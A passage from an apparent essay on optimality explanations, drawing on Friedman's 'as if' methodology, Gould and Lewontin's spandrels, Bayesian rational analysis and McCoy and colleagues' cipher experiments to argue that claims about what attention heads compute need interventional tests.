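Economic theory treats firms as maximising their expected returns, although few managers solve the equations involved. Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that this does not matter, because the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions hold.

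He suggested, for example, that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one sought as much sunlight as its neighbours allowed, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free spot. This hypothesis correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, but less so if something shades that side. It is only about the density of leaves, so it does not require them to know anything or move. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the best angles, because a player who could not somehow get the same results would not be an expert. Firms that fall well short of maximising returns tend to lose money and disappear, whatever their managers think they are doing.

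The usual objection is that successful predictions in familiar conditions support neither a claim about mechanism nor a forecast for new conditions. Friedman accepted much of this. The formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², works for a ball dropped from a roof but is wildly wrong for a feather and noticeably wrong for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet. He thought a hypothesis should include the conditions under which its formula works, but he denied that unrealistic assumptions help to identify them. In the leaves example, he expected the limits to depend on things like the soil and the kind of tree, not on whether leaves can move.

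A simple case shows that Friedman was wrong about the leaves. Suppose a neighbouring tree has shaded the south side for years, and someone cuts it down in midsummer. If leaves could move instantly, the south side would be thick with them the next day. Since they have to grow, it will take a season or more. Friedman could add "after enough time" to the hypothesis, but he would know to add it only because he knows how leaves grow. Someone who knows the mechanism can often predict where an "as if" model will fail.

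Friedman also divided a theory into a language made of tautologies, which he compared to a filing system and judged by its usefulness, and a set of hypotheses that experience could contradict. The theorem that softmax weights maximise expected score plus entropy belongs to the language, since no observation of an attention head could contradict it. The claim that image classifiers are rationally inattentive did lead to predictions about accuracy under noise. But Friedman judged a prediction partly against the accuracy of an alternative theory, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy did not compare their method with simply averaging the neighbouring accuracies.

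### By-products and replacement stories

Natural selection gives biologists a reason to expect well-designed traits, because variants that leave more offspring become more common. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, attacked the habit of dividing an organism into traits and assuming that selection optimised each one. Their title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where the central dome rests on round arches. Any dome built this way leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches, called spandrels. The four at St Mark's hold mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the spaces exist to hold them.

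Gould and Lewontin's biological example was the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, which a museum label suggested may have helped the animal to get up. They did not doubt that it used the legs for something, but a trait's present use does not explain how the trait arose. The animal's ancestors had longer front legs, and these may have shrunk as a side effect of the growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

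Gould and Lewontin also complained that when one adaptive story failed, biologists told another. In 1976 David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. Before egg-laying, the returning males were aggressive towards both the dummy and their mates. Afterwards they were much less aggressive, and Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while it can still cost them offspring. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might just have recognised the dummy, and that showing it for the first time after egg-laying would have tested this. When other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species, the males never attacked their mates after inspecting the dummy. The researchers suggested that replacement mates were scarcer in their species, so that both results agreed with evolutionary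 theory.

Defenders of optimality models reply that the models are meant to test whether biologists have understood the constraints animals face, not to show that selection produces optimal traits. A model specifies what is being maximised, which options are available and what constrains them, and biologists compare its predictions with real animals. Suppose a model predicts that a bird should bring its chicks eight insects per trip, but real birds bring six. The biologist may suspect that a heavy load slows the bird down. This could be one more replacement story, but timing loaded birds would test it. By the same standard, the bluebird researchers' suggestion was acceptable as a hypothesis, and the next step was to count the available mates.

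*Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* accordingly separates the method from adaptationism, roughly the view that selection is the only important influence on evolution and that traits therefore tend to be optimal. The method still depends on strong selection in the case at hand. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, explain that modellers concentrate on traits and leave out genetics because they expect selection to overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on an important trait. That expectation is reasonable for feeding behaviour or sex ratios, which clearly affect reproduction. For a trait that hardly affects reproduction, a failed prediction could have almost any cause, so the model would be a poor test of the constraints.

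### What selects a part of a network

For a part of a network, the obvious counterpart of selection is gradient descent. It is more precise in one respect, because it calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. But the loss is computed for the whole network, and the calculation holds the other parts at their current values. Suppose two heads contribute the numbers a and b, and the loss is (a + b − 1)². Training might end with both at 0.5, or with a at 5 and b at −4, and the loss would be zero either way. An analyst who studied only the first head in the second case might look for an objective that favours 5, although training did not favour that number over any other. Similarly, in the softmax heads that von Oswald and colleagues trained on regression, each head's output contained an unwanted constant that the other head cancelled.

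Training therefore supports only the claim that, if the network has reached a minimum of the loss, no small change to one part alone would lower the loss further. Showing that the part solves a problem of its own takes an additional argument, such as the proof that a linear attention layer trained on regression learns to take one gradient step, or the proofs that training drives some classifiers towards the widest margin.

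Networks also have spandrels. Attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is useful to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and in trained heads it often goes to the first token. Varre and colleagues found such heads more often when the weights were positive and had to sum to one. The constraint on the sum existed before training put the first token to good use, just as the triangular spaces existed before the mosaicists made good use of them.

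Engineers have an advantage over biologists because they can rerun the process under different conditions. Piotrowski and colleagues did this with their small transformers and confirmed that a single head fails, while two succeed, on a task that would require negative attention weights. They used an optimality model to test a stated constraint, as defenders of such models recommend.

Neuroscientists can gain the same advantage by optimising an artificial model for a task that an animal performs. According to *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, if a biological feature then appears in the model, there is a compelling argument that the feature contributes to performance. The argument is incomplete, because optimised models also contain by-products that don't contribute to performance. Removing the feature from the model and optimising again would show whether performance depends on it.

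### Priors chosen to fit

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing system can be explained at three levels. For a cash register, the computational level covers what it does, which is add prices, and why addition is the right operation. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and carries digits, and the third level covers its physical parts. A claim that a system's outputs are optimal belongs to the first level, and many different algorithms could make it true. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson turned this idea into a method called rational analysis, in which a researcher specifies a system's goal, environment and computational limits, then works out how it ought to behave.

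Psychologists who use this method often describe people as making Bayesian inferences. Matt Jones and Bradley Love in 2011, and Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis in 2012, objected that the modeller is free to choose the prior, the likelihood (how probable each hypothesis makes the data) and the loss that the person is supposed to minimise. They argued that this freedom lets a Bayesian account fit almost any behaviour, and Bowers and Davis called such accounts "just-so stories".

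Whatever probability between 0 and 1 someone gives for a coin landing heads, it is easy to find a prior that would lead a Bayesian to the same answer. Suppose the coin lands heads 7 times out of 10, and someone gives the next toss a 60% chance of heads. A Bayesian whose prior amounts to 5 imaginary heads and 5 imaginary tails would agree, since 12/20 is 0.6. If the person had said 90%, a prior of 29 imaginary heads and 1 imaginary tail would have fitted, since 36/40 is 0.9.

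In 2012 Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that the critics had confused a framework with the models built within it. An experiment can refute a particular model with a particular prior, but it can't refute Bayesian inference in general, just as it can't refute neural networks in general. They added that most Bayesian modellers are not trying to prove that people are optimal. The reply is right about models whose priors are fixed in advance. If the coin later has 70 heads in 100 tosses, the first prior implies a forecast of 68% and the second 76%, so either could turn out to be wrong. The original criticism still applies when the modeller readjusts the prior after every experiment.

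The same standard separates two Bayesian accounts of attention. Chedid's account reproduces a head's weights only if the prior takes whatever values the lengths of the keys require. Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal beliefs from the process that generated their data, so they had no prior to adjust. They then looked for those beliefs in the trained network.

### Measuring how optimal a system is

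Real systems are rarely exactly optimal, so a theorist needs some way to decide whether "nearly optimal" is a finding or an excuse. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, turned the degree of optimality into a quantity that data can estimate. Write θ for a neuron's parameters and U(θ) for how well those parameters would serve a proposed purpose. The method supposes that nature drew θ at random with probability

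P(θ | β) ∝ exp(β U(θ))

If β is 0, all permitted parameters are equally likely and the proposed purpose has no influence. As β grows, probability concentrates on the parameters with the highest utility. The formula is a softmax over parameters, with utilities as scores and 1/β as the temperature. The researchers chose it because it gives the most spread-out distribution for a given average utility.

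The data then enter through the likelihood L(β), which is the probability of the recorded responses averaged over all θ with the weights P(θ | β). The test statistic compares the best positive β with zero:

λ = log [max L(β) / L(0)]

Simulating systems with β = 0 shows how large λ becomes by chance. If the recordings determine θ precisely, the utility of the estimated parameters can replace λ as the test statistic, which saves a lot of computing.

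Młynarski and colleagues applied this simpler test to 250 neurons from the visual cortex of macaques. The proposed purpose was sparse coding, in which a neuron responds strongly to a few natural images and hardly at all to most. They compared each neuron's receptive field (the pattern of light and dark it responds to) with random patterns. They found that 204 neurons had higher utility than 95% of the random patterns, whereas about 12 would by chance. The whole population scored 0.69 on a scale where 0 is the average random pattern and 1 is the best possible. The neurons fell into three groups, with 135 scoring 0.94 on average, 95 scoring 0.52 and 20 scoring about 0.

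Random patterns are a weak comparison, since many smooth, compact patterns might outperform them whatever their purpose. A study of 117 cells from rat retinas used a stricter test by comparing two purposes. The first was predictive coding, in which a cell signals the difference between the current light and what the recent past predicts. The second was to transmit as much information as possible about the current light. The cells scored 0.85 for predictive coding. For the second purpose, the best estimate of β was negative, which means that the cells' parameters tended away from those that would have served it well.

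The researchers warn that a more flexible utility function makes it easier to claim that a system is optimal. If the function could take any shape, the method would amount to assuming optimality and inferring the utility function from the data, much as Chalk and colleagues did for networks of simulated neurons.

The method would have a better baseline for artificial networks, because engineers know exactly how they drew the parameters before training. The method also makes precise the sense in which the softmax theorem is uninformative. Let U measure how close a head's attention weights come to maximising expected score plus entropy. Every setting of the parameters achieves the maximum, so U is constant, P(θ | β) is the same for every β, and λ is zero whatever the data. If U instead measured how closely an attention layer's predictions match those of one gradient step, most random layers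 would score badly and λ could be large. Deutch and colleagues ran an informal version of this test by comparing trained GPT models with untrained ones.

### Starting from the stated objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the problem that language models are explicitly trained on, predicting the next word of internet text, rather than search for an unstated one. They then ask what habits that problem should produce. They compare this to explaining why Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. In Anderson's terms, the training task is the goal, the training text is the environment, and the architecture sets the computational limits.

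Their main prediction comes from Bayes' rule. Choosing the most probable output for a given input means maximising

P(input | output) × P(output)

When a model decodes a simple cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But if the model has estimated that factor imperfectly, several candidates will remain possible, and the second factor will favour the more common text. Models should therefore make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely sentence, even though the sentence's probability is irrelevant to the task. McCoy and colleagues also expected rare versions of a task to be harder than common ones, and the probability of the input to matter less than that of the output.

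They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What differed | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a 13-letter shift cipher | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a 13-letter shift cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |

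The mistakes also fit the explanation. When GPT-4 was given a sentence in a rarer cipher that contained the words "was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced fluent English that was almost entirely wrong: "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

This is good evidence, because the researchers derived the predictions from the training task and the results could have contradicted them. A simpler explanation, that models do best at what they have practised most, would account for the rare ciphers and the odd versions of Pig Latin, but it explains less well why the output matters more than the input. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model calculates the two factors separately. They place their analysis at Marr's computational level, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also places it there.

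A year later McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which had been trained to reason step by step before answering. It was much more accurate than earlier models, but its success at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letter of each word and 99.9% on those made from the second, but used far more reasoning tokens on the latter. The common and rare ways of sorting words also looked equally easy until the researchers used lists in which every word began with *i*. Accuracy reveals the effect only when a task is hard enough to cause mistakes, and all these models are now several generations old.

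The retest was a weaker test of the approach than the original experiments. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to its training in reasoning. They explain its remaining sensitivity to probability by next-word prediction, which was probably also part of its training. If that sensitivity had disappeared, they could have credited the reasoning training for that too. Gould and Lewontin objected to similar flexibility in adaptationist explanations. Researchers who appeal to several kinds of training need to specify in advance how much each should contribute, or their account will fit any result.

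### Why claims about mechanism need interventions

Habits such as these show little about what any attention head is doing. Researchers once hoped to infer this from attention weights, which seem to show which words a model relied on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute that followed. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that removing heavily weighted words often made little difference. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter answered that the actual weights may still play a part in the prediction even if alternative weights exist.

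Each side had a point, and neither point depends on whether the weights are optimal. If all the tokens have the same value vector, the weights still maximise expected score plus entropy, but they don't affect the prediction, because the head's output is the same for any weights that sum to one. To find out whether a component matters, researchers have to change it and check the output.

The simplest change is to remove a head, usually by setting its output to zero. In one translation network with 48 heads, Elena Voita and colleagues removed 79% of the heads and lost only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality. Kadem and Zheng caution that zeroing a head can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and that other heads may take over its work. Removal also shows at most that a head matters, and doesn't identify what it computes, especially if the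 head does several jobs.

To tell two optimality readings apart, we need a more specific change, one that alters a quantity they treat differently. The two-layer network discussed earlier learns from the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and predicts 4.5 for the query 3. In the first reading, each layer takes one gradient step of size 0.2 (0.1 for each example), and the first layer replaces the stored answers, 2 and 4, with the remaining errors, 1 and 2.

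In the second reading, the network takes only one gradient step. The first layer uses the inputs to set the step size to 0.3 and leaves the answers unchanged, and the second layer computes 0.15 × (2×3 + 4×6), which is also 4.5. If the first layer always sets the step size to 0.2 × (2 − 0.1S), where S is the sum of the squared inputs, the two readings agree for every pair of examples with single-number inputs, so no test of the network's predictions could tell them apart.

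An intervention could distinguish the two readings. We could stop the network after the first layer, add 1 to the number stored for the second example, and then run the second layer. If the network is taking two steps, the change will act as extra error and raise the prediction by 0.1 × 6, to 5.1. If it is taking one larger step, the change will act as part of the answer and raise the prediction by 0.15 × 6, to 5.4. Any other result would count against both readings.

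The intervention tests whether the network uses the stored numbers, as well as whether it contains them. Looking at whether the numbers are 1 and 2 or 2 and 4 would not test use, because a network can contain a number that it never uses. The intervention is also a small change, so it is less likely than a deletion to put the network into an unfamiliar state. In a large language model, it would be hard to find where such a number is stored, if the model stores one at all.

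For some pairs of readings, no intervention could favour one over the other. The entropy problem and the shopper's budget problem, for example, both have the softmax weights as their solution for every set of scores, and neither implies anything about how a head computes those weights. They are not rival accounts of the mechanism, so an analyst can use whichever is more convenient.
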